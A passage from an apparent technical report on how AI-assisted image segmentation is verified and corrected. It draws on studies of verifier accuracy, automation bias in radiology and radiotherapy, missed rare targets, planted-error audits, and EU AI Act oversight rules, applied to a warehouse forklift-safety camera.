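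If reviewers mark 3% of the regions as wrong, the log doesn't show whether the model was wrong in 3% and they caught every error, or wrong in 6% and they caught half. An annotator who answers "nothing missing" can still be mistaken, but has at least looked for missing objects.

Editing is awkward as well as slow, which is another reason to postpone it. *FocalClick-XL* (2025), a paper on click-based segmentation, points out a problem with many existing tools, which predict every pixel again after each click. A click that adds a worker's shoe might also change the outline of the head, which was already right. The paper includes a set of flawed starting masks for testing correction, because the usual test sets provide none.

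Tests of these tools may also underestimate the editing effort, because they often use simulated clicks. Sporring describes RClicks, a project that collected 475,544 real clicks and used them to build a more realistic simulation. Reaching an IoU of 0.9 took roughly 5% to 29% more clicks in that simulation than in the conventional one.

### What the staged checks save

Carion and colleagues timed their engine on food and drink, a domain that neither SAM 3 nor the AI verifiers had trained on, with specialised phrases such as "kefir" and "pastille". They had the same pairs annotated in four ways.

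| Way of working | Phrase present | Phrase absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People draw all masks from scratch | 236 s | 71 s | 90 s |
| People start from proposed masks, without staged checks | 205 s | 70 s | 86 s |
| People do the staged checks and the correction | 207 s | 30 s | 50 s |
| AI verifiers do the checks, people do the correction | 152 s | 6 s | 23 s |

The averages follow from the share of negatives. With 88.5% of phrases absent and 11.5% present, the last two are

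0.885 × 30 + 0.115 × 207 = 26.6 + 23.8 ≈ 50 s

0.885 × 6 + 0.115 × 152 = 5.3 + 17.5 ≈ 23 s

Proposed masks on their own saved only four seconds per pair. Staged checks saved another 36 seconds, all of it on pairs whose phrase was absent. When the phrase was present, the staged checks added two seconds. AI verifiers then cut the time by 80% for pairs with absent phrases and by 27% for pairs with present ones.

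The benefit therefore depends heavily on the share of phrases that are present. If half had been present, the averages would have been about 154 s from scratch, 119 s with human checks and 79 s with AI verifiers. The full engine would have been about twice as fast as drawing from scratch, instead of nearly four times. Looking for "person" in night-time frames of empty warehouse aisles would resemble Meta's mix, but annotating a busy loading bay would not.

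In the fastest setting, present phrases make up 11.5% of the pairs but take 77% of the human time. Faster checking can't save much more time there, so further gains would have to come from better proposals or quicker correction.

The absolute times are probably too high for a warehouse. Annotators often had to look up specialised food phrases, which they would not need to do for a word like "forklift", and this helps explain why they took more than a minute to confirm that something was absent. On the other hand, the 23 seconds do not include the human labelling used to train the verifiers. Carion and colleagues consider the annotations from all four settings similar in quality, but they base this on the verifiers' accuracy, not on a comparison of the finished masks.

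### Video and medical images

The same approach was slower than drawing from scratch in video, where a mask has to follow its object through the whole clip. Carion and colleagues tested an all-human version of the engine, using only clips in which the object named by the phrase appeared. Drawing from scratch took 2,307 seconds (about 38 minutes) per pair. Starting from proposed masks and checking them in stages took 3,221 seconds (about 54 minutes), or 40% longer.

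Annotators took longer with the proposals but tracked 1,860 objects instead of 1,700, about 9% more. Carion and colleagues attribute the additional objects to the proposals, which draw attention to places where objects might be, and the longer time to the work of verifying and correcting the proposals. On average, annotators spent 15 more minutes per pair and found 0.24 more objects, so each additional object took about an hour. That may be reasonable if the object is a worker whom the model would otherwise learn to ignore, but it is hard to justify for a cardboard box.

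The fall from 90 to 50 seconds came from absent phrases, so it should not be compared with this result. The relevant comparison is with images that contain the phrase, where the all-human engine was 12% faster than drawing from scratch. That is a small gain compared with the considerable loss of time in video.

Assistance sometimes speeds up video work. Sporring reports a study of surgical videos by Dendukuri and colleagues, in which two trained annotators needed 6.34 minutes per video by hand, 3.56 minutes with a model that learned from their corrections, and 1.60 minutes with SAM 2. The tasks differ, and Meta's proposed masks may have needed more correction because its video process deliberately favours crowded clips in which tracking tends to fail.

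In medical images, the time saved by correcting a model's masks instead of annotating manually varies with the structure. In XpertLoop, one project that Sporring reviews, correction took up to 90.3% less time for kidneys but only up to 48.2% less for tumours. One annotator did each timed task. In another project, RootPainter3D, a physician outlined 933 hearts while a model learned from the physician's corrections. The last ten hearts took 122 seconds each, compared with 421 seconds by hand. Sporring cautions that savings measured late in a project, when the model is at its best, do not show how much time the whole project saved.

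### How accurate are the verifiers?

Carion and colleagues tested the verifiers on cases that several people had reviewed. They treated one person's answer as the human prediction and the majority answer of the others as correct, then tested the AI verifier the same way.

| | Single annotator | AI verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mask quality | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Exhaustivity | 81.8% | 81.1% |

These figures measure agreement with other annotators, not correctness. Suppose five people review a mask that omits a worker's dark shoes. Four accept it, and one rejects it because the shoes are missing. When the test compares that person's answer with the other four, it counts the answer as wrong, but it would count an AI verifier's acceptance of the mask as right. Some masks are also borderline, and people can read the same phrase in different ways, so a human score of 75% does not mean that annotators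 misjudge a quarter of all masks.

The verifier's small lead on mask quality is also not very surprising. It learned from millions of answers from many people, so it tends to give the answer that most of them would give. An individual annotator has personal habits and makes occasional mistakes, so a model can predict the majority answer better than one annotator does, even if it sees nothing that the annotator can't.

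When Meta moved to new kinds of images, the mask-quality verifier typically needed no new training to perform as well as people. The exhaustivity verifier was typically worse than people at first and needed thousands of human labels from the new domain to catch up. A likely reason is that a hole or a ragged edge looks much the same in a mask of a kettle or a forklift. But to confirm that every person in a warehouse frame has a mask, a verifier has to recognise people from above, in helmets and half hidden by pallets. It also has to apply the site's rule on whether a driver behind a windscreen counts as a person.

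A site that wants an AI exhaustivity verifier should therefore plan time to collect local labels. People in the timing experiment needed 30 seconds to check an absent phrase, and at that rate 3,000 labels would take 25 hours.

General vision-language models can check masks without special training, though perhaps less well. Sahoo and Gkioxari (2026), in *Conversational Image Segmentation*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether masks matched more complicated requests, such as "the luggage sturdy enough to use as a step". The model and the human annotators agreed in about 70% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret because the annotators saw the model's decision before making their own, which may have raised the agreement. They were also told to reject some accurate masks to avoid near-duplicates, which lowered it.

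The model typically erred by accepting masks that covered only some of the qualifying objects. For the luggage request, it accepted a mask of two pieces although others in the picture also qualified. Checking exhaustivity, the harder of Meta's two questions, therefore seems to be hard for a general model as well.

Teams can measure how many errors a verifier misses by having people check a random sample of what it accepted. *RSReasoner* (2026), a project on overhead images, combined such an audit with full inspection. People inspected all 165,023 masks that had passed an earlier stage and removed 10.6% of them. An AI verifier then checked the text queries for the remaining masks. The team considered false acceptances when choosing this verifier because they go straight into the finished dataset.

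People later reviewed 6,523 of the 106,610 accepted queries and found faults in 295 (4.5%). If the sample is representative, about 4,800 of the accepted queries are faulty. Estimating how many good queries the verifier rejected would require reviewing a sample of the rejects too.

### Spreading one correction to similar images

When a model makes the same mistake repeatedly, correcting each instance separately wastes time. With SAM 3, the user can draw a box around an object that the model missed, and the model then searches the same image for others like it.

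Carion and colleagues simulated this and measured the results with a score out of 100, which combines whether the model recognises that the object is present with how well its masks match the reference masks. Adding three boxes to the phrase raised the score by 21.6 points, to 2 points above what perfect repairs to individual objects achieved with the same number of boxes. The gain levelled off after four boxes, because an example can help the model find missed objects but cannot repair a poor outline.

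*Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (Shaeri, Woo and colleagues, 2025) applies corrections made on one image to others. Its main dataset, for environmental monitoring, has 480 outdoor images from 80 sites. Segmentation models often confused the sky with shade structures or buildings in these images, partly because they relied on colour.

To correct such an error, the user clicks on the wrongly labelled area. The software selects the connected pixels that look similar, and the user gives them the right class. The software then stores the colours and textures of the corrected region and searches the other images for similar regions. It automatically applies the same correction to the five best matches if their similarity score is at least 0.85 and both the colours and the segmentation model's internal features support the match. Weaker matches go to a person,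 who can confirm them.

Corrections took 24 seconds per image with this system, compared with 54 seconds for ordinary click-based refinement and 95 seconds for labelling pixels by hand. After people had corrected 50 images, the software made 62% of the edits automatically. Training on the corrections raised the models' IoU, averaged over the classes, by 8 to 9 points on the outdoor images and by 2 to 3 points on two public benchmarks.

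It is unclear how much of this is due to spreading corrections. As Sporring notes, the interface, the automatic edits and the retraining all changed together, and the timings have no margins of error. In the user study, 12 participants corrected 20 images each. Shaeri and colleagues also found that experts made better corrections than non-experts, and that fixing some errors required several steps that were hard to express in the interface.

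The larger gap is the lack of an error rate for the automatic edits. With five matches per correction, one mistake by the user can produce six wrong masks. These masks are all wrong in the same way, and such systematic errors are worse for training than isolated ones.

A correct edit can also cause errors when it is copied to frames that match only superficially. For example, an annotator might extend a worker's mask to include a dark patch below the trousers because it is a shoe. In other frames, a patch of the same colour and texture may be a shadow on the floor. Copying the correction would extend those masks downwards and place the workers closer to the camera than they are. The threshold of 0.85 offers little protection against this, because frames from a fixed camera all look alike.

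Checking the copies would take much less time than making each correction by hand. If a person needs four seconds to accept or reject each copy, as in the study by Benenson and colleagues, checking five takes 20 seconds, while making five separate corrections at 24 seconds each would take two minutes. Recording which correction each copy came from would also be sensible, so that anyone who withdraws a faulty correction can withdraw its copies too.

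Another way to reuse corrections is to show them to the model as examples and let it segment each new image itself. Sporring describes MultiverSeg, which keeps finished images and their masks for reference and needs no retraining. Mistakes can still carry over to later images. Torpey and colleagues put the same images in 100 random orders and found that the order affected the quality of the masks. The gap in Dice score between the best and worst orders was about six percentage points wider with five clicks per image than with twenty, so order apparently matters more when users correct less. These experiments used simulated clicks, so they don't show how much time people would save.

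### Does an AI verifier share its teachers' blind spots?

Meta's verifiers probably learn some of the human annotators' mistakes. They trained on more than 200 million examples, then on about 10 million high-quality human labels. If most annotators accept a mask without shoes because the shoes are hard to tell from a dark floor, the verifier learns that such masks are acceptable, however many labels it trains on. The accuracy test would not reveal this, because it compares the verifier's answers with the majority answer of human annotators.

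The data engine could reinforce the problem. SAM 3 trains on the masks that the verifiers accept, so the next version of the model may learn a flaw they overlook and produce it more regularly. The same verifiers would then let it through again. Carion and colleagues do not report a test for this loop, so the size of the effect is unknown.

There is better evidence that the verifiers do not make all the same mistakes as the segmentation model. On a benchmark for which people drew the masks without seeing SAM 3's proposals, SAM 3 alone scored 54.0 on the combined score described above. When Carion and colleagues used the exhaustivity verifier instead of SAM 3 to judge whether an object was present, the score rose to 61.2. Also removing the masks that the other verifier rejected raised it to 62.3. Human annotators scored 72.8, so the verifiers closed nearly half the gap between SAM 3 and people.

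They helped much less in crowded scenes, where the score rose from 60.3 to 62.7. People scored 70.4, so about three quarters of the gap between the original score and human performance remained. Crowded scenes are likely to matter most for a safety rule about people and forklifts.

A verifier may detect that a worker has no mask, but it cannot add one. Carion and colleagues trained SAM 3 on food and drink data that only AI had checked. When they mixed in an equal share of high-quality general data, the results eventually matched those from data that people had checked and corrected. Without the general data, the gap was larger, mainly because the AI-checked images still lacked some masks that a person would have added.

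Using several models as verifiers reduces dependence on any one of them. *VIGOR* (2026) had three vision-language models choose the best of several candidate masks or reject them all, and kept a mask only if at least two models chose it. Even the two models that agreed most often made the same choice in only 44.5% of cases, so the rule filters out many individual errors, though not those that two models share.

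A verifier can also learn without human accept-or-reject labels. *Audit After Segmentation* (2026) starts from correct masks in videos and damages them in known ways, such as cutting pieces out, enlarging the mask or substituting a mask of the wrong object. Each type of mask comes with a recommended action, so the verifier can learn from errors whose type is known. It may miss types of error that nobody thought to construct.

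A warehouse can use measured positions to test whether annotators and the AI verifier share blind spots. Someone in dark shoes could stand at marked points on the floor, at known distances from a parked forklift, while the camera records. If the annotators and the verifier both accept masks that place this person 30 cm from the true position, they share an error that comparing their judgments would not have revealed.

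## How reliably do experts catch the machine's errors?

Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, tested whether 13 physicians at University Hospital Essen in Germany fully corrected the mistakes in outlines proposed by a machine. In nearly nine comparisons out of ten, the worse starting outline led to the worse final outline, so the physicians did not fully correct the machine's mistakes.

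### Corrected outlines keep part of the error

The study concerned radiotherapy for bladder cancer. The bladder changes shape as it fills, so software must transfer the outline of the treatment region from one scan to the next, and a physician then corrects it. Guberina and colleagues took pairs of scans from the same treatment session and transferred the outline in three ways. One method deformed it to follow the bladder and rectum, another also matched the brightness of the two scans, and the third copied it unchanged. Over three months, each physician corrected each case from all three starting outlines, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one. The physicians had up to 100 minutes for ten cases.

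The team measured errors against a reference that did not come from anyone's corrections. To make it, they chose 13 small parts of the outlines near landmarks such as the edge of a bone, lined up the two scans at each landmark, and copied the original outline across. The error was the average distance from this reference.

The team compared the results from the two deforming methods for each part and each physician, giving 169 pairs. If the corrections had removed the influence of the starting outline, the outline that was worse before correction would have stayed worse in about half the pairs. It stayed worse in 151 (89.4%). The physicians did respond to the larger errors, adjusting the worse outline more in 119 pairs.

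These adjustments were not enough because the physicians corrected only part of each error, leaving 70% of it on average. At that rate, a physician moves an outline that starts 10 mm off by 3 mm, leaving it 7 mm off, and moves one that starts 4 mm off by 1.2 mm, leaving it 2.8 mm off. The worse outline gets the larger correction but still ends up less accurate.

In the warehouse, this could leave a wrong verdict in place. The mask with the missing shoes shrank the computed gap to the forklift from 3.2 m to 2.9 m. A reviewer who left 70% of that error would raise the computed gap to only 2.99 m, so the verdict would still be "violated".

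The physicians differed widely in how much of the error they corrected. The best left 43% of it, while the least effective removed none on average. Outlining experience helped moderately. Physicians with more than two years of it left 12 to 13 percentage points less of the error than those with six months to two years, but those with more than four years did no better than those with two to four.

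The figures describe large local errors, because the team had searched 213 treatment sessions for places where the two deforming methods differed by more than 5 mm. At least one of the outlines must be more than 2.5 mm off at each of these places. The 89.4% is not a rate for all outlines, because where two starting outlines nearly coincide, ordinary variation in drawing would probably determine which one ends up worse. The partial correction seems to be more general. On the rest of the outlines, where the two methods typically differed by 1.8 mm, 75% of the difference remained after correction. However, there was no independent reference for those parts, and all the physicians worked at one hospital.

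It is also unclear how much of this is due to deference to the software. The treatment region includes tissue around the tumour that may contain invisible spread, so its edge does not always follow a boundary on the scan. A physician who can't see where the edge belongs has little reason to move it. A worker's shoe has a definite edge, so reviewers may correct its outline more completely in good light. In a dark aisle, they would have much the same trouble seeing where the edge belongs as the physicians do.

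### Agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Two people who correct the same outline leave some of the same errors in it, so their results can be similar without being right. Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of AI-assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, found this pattern with two radiation oncologists, each with more than ten years of experience. The oncologists outlined the prostate and nearby organs by hand. Two months later, they began correcting outlines that a commercial AI tool had drawn for the same patients. A panel of three experts jointly drew the reference outlines.

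In 15 patients, the Dice score between two oncologists' prostate outlines rose from 0.78 when both drew by hand to 0.89 when both started from the AI outline. For the rectum, it rose from 0.76 to 0.90. Arjmandi and colleagues then compared the outlines of 25 patients with the reference. Prostate outlines that started from the AI's matched the reference less closely than those drawn by hand.

| Dice score with the reference | Prostate | Rectum | Bladder |
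|---|---|---|---|
| AI outline, unedited | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| First oncologist, by hand | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| First oncologist, correcting the AI | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Second oncologist, by hand | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Second oncologist, correcting the AI | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

When oncologists corrected the AI's prostate outlines, they closed about two thirds of the accuracy gap between those outlines and the ones they each drew by hand. The AI's bladder outlines were good from the start, and the corrected versions were at least as accurate as the hand-drawn ones. Whether an AI outline helps an expert therefore seems to depend on how good it already is.

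Physicians who correct the same AI outline can agree closely and still be inaccurate. Suppose the AI places an edge 10 mm too far out. One physician pulls it back to 7.5 mm and the other to 6.5 mm, so they differ by 1 mm but are both about 7 mm off. Working by hand, one might draw the edge 3 mm too far out and the other 3 mm too far in. They would differ by 6 mm, but each would be only 3 mm off, and the average of their outlines would be correct. Starting from the same mask turns part of the random error into systematic error, which averaging can't remove and which does more harm in training data. High agreement among annotators, or between annotators and a verifier like those of SAM 3, is therefore weak evidence of accuracy when everyone has seen the same proposed mask.

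Arjmandi and colleagues point out that the oncologists may have stopped editing deliberately. Someone short of time can reasonably decide that an outline is good enough and that a few millimetres won't affect the treatment. The study can't distinguish this from automation bias, since nobody asked the oncologists why they stopped. A reviewer who has judged a mask good enough needs a clearer standard, such as "the feet must be right to within two pixels", rather than a warning about automation bias.

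### Errors in the settings

Reviewers can also examine an output closely and miss a mistake in the instructions that produced it. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, using software that draws the outlines and plans the radiotherapy automatically. A user still enters the dose and the safety margin around the target. They prepared plans for 20 prostate patients and deliberately entered wrong values for five. Five medical physicists with three months to ten years of experience then reviewed the plans as they normally would, without seeing the form that contained the entries.

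Experts were fairly good at spotting a wrong dose. Court and colleagues report that the experts caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions and never questioned a correct one. The rate is approximate because the paper shows two wrong prescriptions in its list of cases but three in its results.

Four plans had a margin of 3 mm in every direction, where the standard was mostly 5 or 6 mm. Two physicists never commented on margins, so they missed all four. The other three caught all four but also objected to many correct margins. Their specificity, the share of correct plans they left alone, was 13%, 31% and 63%, which works out at 14, 11 and 6 false objections across 16 correct plans each. In total, only 12 of their 43 objections (28%) were justified.

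That makes their perfect detection rate less impressive. The physicist with 14 false objections flagged 18 of the 20 plans, and picking 18 plans at random would include all four wrong ones 63% of the time.

Court and colleagues also tried two aids. In half the plans, the name of the outlined region indicated whether the margin was standard, but the reviewers seemed to pay little attention to the names. Later the team added a reference outline with a 5 mm margin, which did not make the objections more accurate. One physicist who had ignored margins began to flag them in this last round, after the team had drawn attention to the problem. Margins are difficult to check partly because they are three-dimensional and hard to measure on screen, and because different programs draw the same margin slightly differently.

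The usual quality figures did not reveal the mistake because the software calculated them with the same wrong margin, so the plans appeared to meet their dose targets. With the correct margin, the typical dose that reached at least 98% of the prostate region was 56.2 gray, not 59.0, which is below the required 57.0.

The warehouse equivalent is an installer who enters a minimum distance of 2 m instead of 3 m. Every mask and measured distance is right, and a supervisor who checks a frame sees a worker 2.6 m from the forklift and the verdict "complied". A computer can instantly compare the setting with the site's approved value, so it makes little sense to rely on a person to notice the error. Court and colleagues likewise favour default values for each institution, and alerts when someone changes one.

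### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

Automation bias has its strongest effects when the machine offers a conclusion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

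| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Every image came with a suggestion, so these figures don't show how much worse the readers did than they would have done alone. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that far more of the suggestions were wrong than would be in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but not how often this would happen in a hospital.

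Overall accuracy can hide the problem if the machine is usually right. Suppose 5% of suggestions are wrong and inexperienced readers perform as they did in this experiment. They would rate 76.7% of all images correctly, only three points less than with a flawless system, even though they would misjudge four out of five images that came with a wrong suggestion. A site that wants to know whether its reviewers catch errors has to measure their accuracy on the wrong suggestions separately.

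Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers each assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI marked something harmless as an aneurysm, the share of "unremarkable" ratings fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers, but stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. The percentages are based on 30 ratings per group and apply to false marks, which draw the reader's attention to a specific place.

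When the pipeline misses an object, the reviewer has no mask to check. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it is the closest parallel to reviewing an image in which the pipeline has failed to mask a worker. If reviewers come to treat an unmarked aisle as empty, they will be least likely to catch the pipeline's worst errors.

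AI assistance can make people worse at catching the cases the machine gets wrong and still raise the total number of detections. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 women that Sánchez also reviews, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Errors in a good segmentation model are also harder to catch because they are rare, even for reviewers who don't trust the machine at all. Reviewers see mostly acceptable masks, and people searching for something rare often fail to notice it when it appears.

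Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, studied how often people miss rare targets in an artificial version of baggage screening. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold. At 1%, people usually declared an image empty faster than they found a target in an image that contained one. In later experiments with more realistic luggage images, false alarms fell as misses rose. People could tell targets from other objects about as well when targets were rare as when they were common, but they needed more evidence to report one.

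Fleck and Mitroff (2007) disagreed about the cause. In their experiments, many misses were slips by people who had got used to pressing the "absent" key and pressed it too soon. When participants could correct their last answer, they caught many of these mistakes. An undo button is therefore a useful and easy addition to any review screen. It would not solve the whole problem, because the effect was harder to eliminate in more difficult searches, such as the one with luggage images.

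The best evidence from experts at work is in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. This raised the share of images with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognising an added case. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

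In the laboratory, all six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, and at least one radiologist found each of the other eight, so the cancers were visible. Besides the difference in how common cancer was, the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the misses in the clinic, because people should try harder when they believe the patients are real.

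For mask review, this means that the reviewer catches a smaller share of the bad masks as the model improves. As a rough illustration using the mammography rates, suppose half of 1,000 masks are bad and the reviewer misses 12% of them, letting 60 through. If the model improves until only ten masks are bad, the reviewer misses 30% and lets three through. Nearly all of the reduction in missed masks comes from the better model.

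Review flags partly counteract this. If a third of the flagged masks are bad, the reviewer finds errors often enough to keep expecting them. But a site also needs to check a random sample of unflagged images to estimate how many errors the flags miss. Errors should be very rare in that sample, so reviewers will overlook some of them, and the audit will make the pipeline look better than it is.

### Planting known errors

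A site can correct the audit for errors that reviewers miss by planting some errors of its own. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 unflagged frames and find seven workers without segmentation masks. The site had also deleted the masks of 50 other workers, and the reviewers notice 35 of those, or 70%. If real omissions are about as hard to see, the sample probably contained 7 / 0.7 = 10 of them. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%, which puts the estimate between about 8 and 12. Allowing for chance in the number of real omissions found would widen that range.

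Evans and colleagues suggest using their method for routine audits of this kind. They had to invent names and records to keep the inserted cases out of the hospital's official reports. A warehouse would need to restore the masks after each audit and make sure that a planted error never suppresses a real alarm.

Planted targets can also improve detection. Airports in many countries already insert images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of bags and tell screeners at once when they have spotted one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this kind of practice helps people find real targets. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, and the T appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with feedback to 250 ordinary ones raised the detection rate in the ordinary trials. The gain was similar whether the extra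 trials came in one block, with a T in half of them, or were spread throughout, with a T in all of them. In a harder version with two possible targets, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

The benefit depended on which targets the team planted. When participants had to look for both T and O, but only one of the two ever appeared in the planted trials, detection of the other did not improve. Eye tracking in the harder version suggested that this was because participants looked first at items resembling the target they had seen planted most often, without inspecting more of the display before giving up. If a site plants only ragged outlines, its reviewers may get better at noticing those but not at noticing a missing worker. The planted errors therefore need to include every kind that could change a verdict.

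The evidence on false alarms and on professional settings is less settled. False alarms stayed below about 2% in these experiments, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that in an earlier study by Wolfe's group, bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased both detections and false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. This leaves open how planted cases compare with a single unaided reader, the usual arrangement in most mask review.

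### A second reader

A second reader helps if the two people make different mistakes. Of the ten possible pairs among the five physicists in the margin study, only the two who never checked margins would have missed the wrong ones. The other nine pairs would have caught every wrong margin, but they would also have raised both members' false objections.

Adding readers helps much less when they all start from the same faulty outline. When Guberina and colleagues merged 13 physicians' corrections into a consensus outline, about 62% of the initial error remained, which was not clearly better than the 70% that remained after individual physicians' corrections. Searching in pairs doesn't reliably overcome the rare-target effect either. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which adding a second searcher reduced the effect and another in which it did not. A second reader probably helps most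 when they see the image without the first reader's result, and ideally without the machine's mask.

### Drawing before seeing the mask

Experts could avoid being influenced by a mask by forming a judgement before they see it, but none of the experiments above tested this sequence directly. The prostate study comes closest. Its hand-drawn prostate outlines were more accurate than the corrected ones, but the oncologists drew and corrected in separate sessions and never compared the two versions. Drawing the bladder by hand would have taken extra work without improving accuracy.

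Drawing everything twice would also use up most of the time that the machine saves. A quicker method would have the reviewer supply only the fact the rule needs. Before the forklift mask appears, the reviewer could click where the worker's feet touch the floor, and the software could then show the mask only if its lowest point is more than a few pixels from the click. This takes seconds and records what the reviewer saw unaided. A site could plant errors to test whether this reduces the 70% of error that physicians left in place.

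Regular unaided work may also help preserve skill. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. Their detection rate for precancerous growths in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their centres introduced AI for other examinations. The study compared only the three months before and after the change, so other causes are possible.

### Showing uncertainty, and training people to expect errors

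In a report by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch proposes showing the probability of each AI output, explaining how the system reasons, and making users feel accountable for their own decisions. The mammography experiment did not test these suggestions.

For masks, displaying uncertainty may not be enough. Segmentation models give low uncertainty to many of the objects they miss, so a coloured uncertainty map would show low uncertainty where the mask omits the worker. This could make the reviewer more confident that the aisle is empty. A learned error map might do better, but its effect on reviewers is untested. Reviewers might also fail to use a display that is correct. In the margin study, the region names contained the right information, but reviewers made no use of it.

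General training also seems insufficient. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six written cases with help from a language model. Those who received deliberately wrong advice in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The course did not eliminate the effect of wrong advice, but the trial can't show whether it reduced that effect, because all the physicians had taken the course.

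### Tracking editing time against overlap

In *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, Chupetlovska, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2025) recommend that departments track both the Dice score of AI masks and the time people spend adjusting them. They suspect automation bias if an unchanged model's score rises over time while adjustment time falls. When reviewers edit less, the final masks stay closer to the AI's, so the model appears to have improved.

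The measure is worth having because most annotation tools can record these figures with almost no effort. But the same trend would appear if the images became easier or reviewers got faster with the editing tool. The measure would also miss a bias present from the start, since neither figure would change if reviewers left 70% of every error uncorrected in both the first month and the twelfth. A set of images with planted errors can settle what the trend means. If editing time falls and reviewers still catch the same share of planted errors, they have become faster, but if that share falls too, they have become less careful.

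Where some error will remain, a site can also allow for it in the rule. Guberina and colleagues calculated the radiation dose in the areas that the consensus outlines still failed to cover. With a safety margin of 3 mm, 23% of those areas received too low a dose, compared with 8% at 7 mm. A warehouse could likewise sound the alarm at 3.3 m instead of 3 m, though this would cause more false alarms.

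### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, especially when the system supplies information or recommendations for a human decision.

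The article sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer has to catch. Awareness is a modest requirement given how the trained physicians performed. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A provider who wants evidence that oversight works would have to do more than the article requires, for example by measuring how well reviewers catch planted errors.

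Whether Article 14 covers the forklift camera depends on how the site uses it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, so a camera whose log is used in staff appraisals would probably qualify. A simple proximity alarm might instead fall under the rules for safety components of machinery. The Act originally applied the high-risk requirements to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so operators should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to them.

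## What should be done when experts disagree about an image?

Experts who work without seeing each other's masks, or the machine's, are harder to mislead. But they also disagree more often, and someone has to settle each disagreement in a way that suits its cause.

### Missing information, vague definitions and slips

Experts may disagree about an image because it lacks the information they need. For example, when three experts label the same frame of a forklift and a worker in a dark aisle, one might record the forklift as moving and the other two as stationary. The team then needs to get more data, such as the view from another camera, or label the forklift's motion "unknown".

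A vague definition can also divide the experts. Suppose the forks stick out 1 m in front of the forklift, and one expert includes them in the mask while the other two stop at the body. A worker 3.5 m in front of the body is only 2.5 m from the tips of the forks, so one mask gives "violated" and the other two give "complied". Carion and colleagues give the similar example of whether "mirror" includes the frame. Someone has to decide whether forks count, write the decision down and relabel the frames where the experts treated them differently. More images won't help, because everyone can already see the forks.

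Experts may also disagree because one of them overlooked something, such as a second worker behind some pallets. That expert would agree as soon as someone pointed out the worker, so the team should correct the mask and leave the definition unchanged.

Choosing the wrong remedy wastes effort or does harm. If a team treats the disagreement about the forks as a slip and corrects only one frame, the same disagreement will come up in the next. Taking a vote on the dark frame would record a guess as a fact.

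*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) makes the same distinction in more general terms, based on 132 publications and ten interviews with people who annotate data or manage annotation. Its categories of impossibility, ambiguity and error correspond to the three cases above. It adds subjectivity and the identity of the annotator, which matter more for questions such as whether a load looks unstable. The paper also notes that annotators can all misread an instruction in the same way, which is another reason why agreement doesn't prove quality.

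The pattern of disagreements hints at their cause. Disputes over a definition should recur in clear images, with the same people on the same sides. Disputes over missing information should cluster in dark or blocked views, and careless mistakes should be scattered. Asking each expert to choose a reason, such as "can't see", "definition unclear" or "my mistake", would take even less effort.

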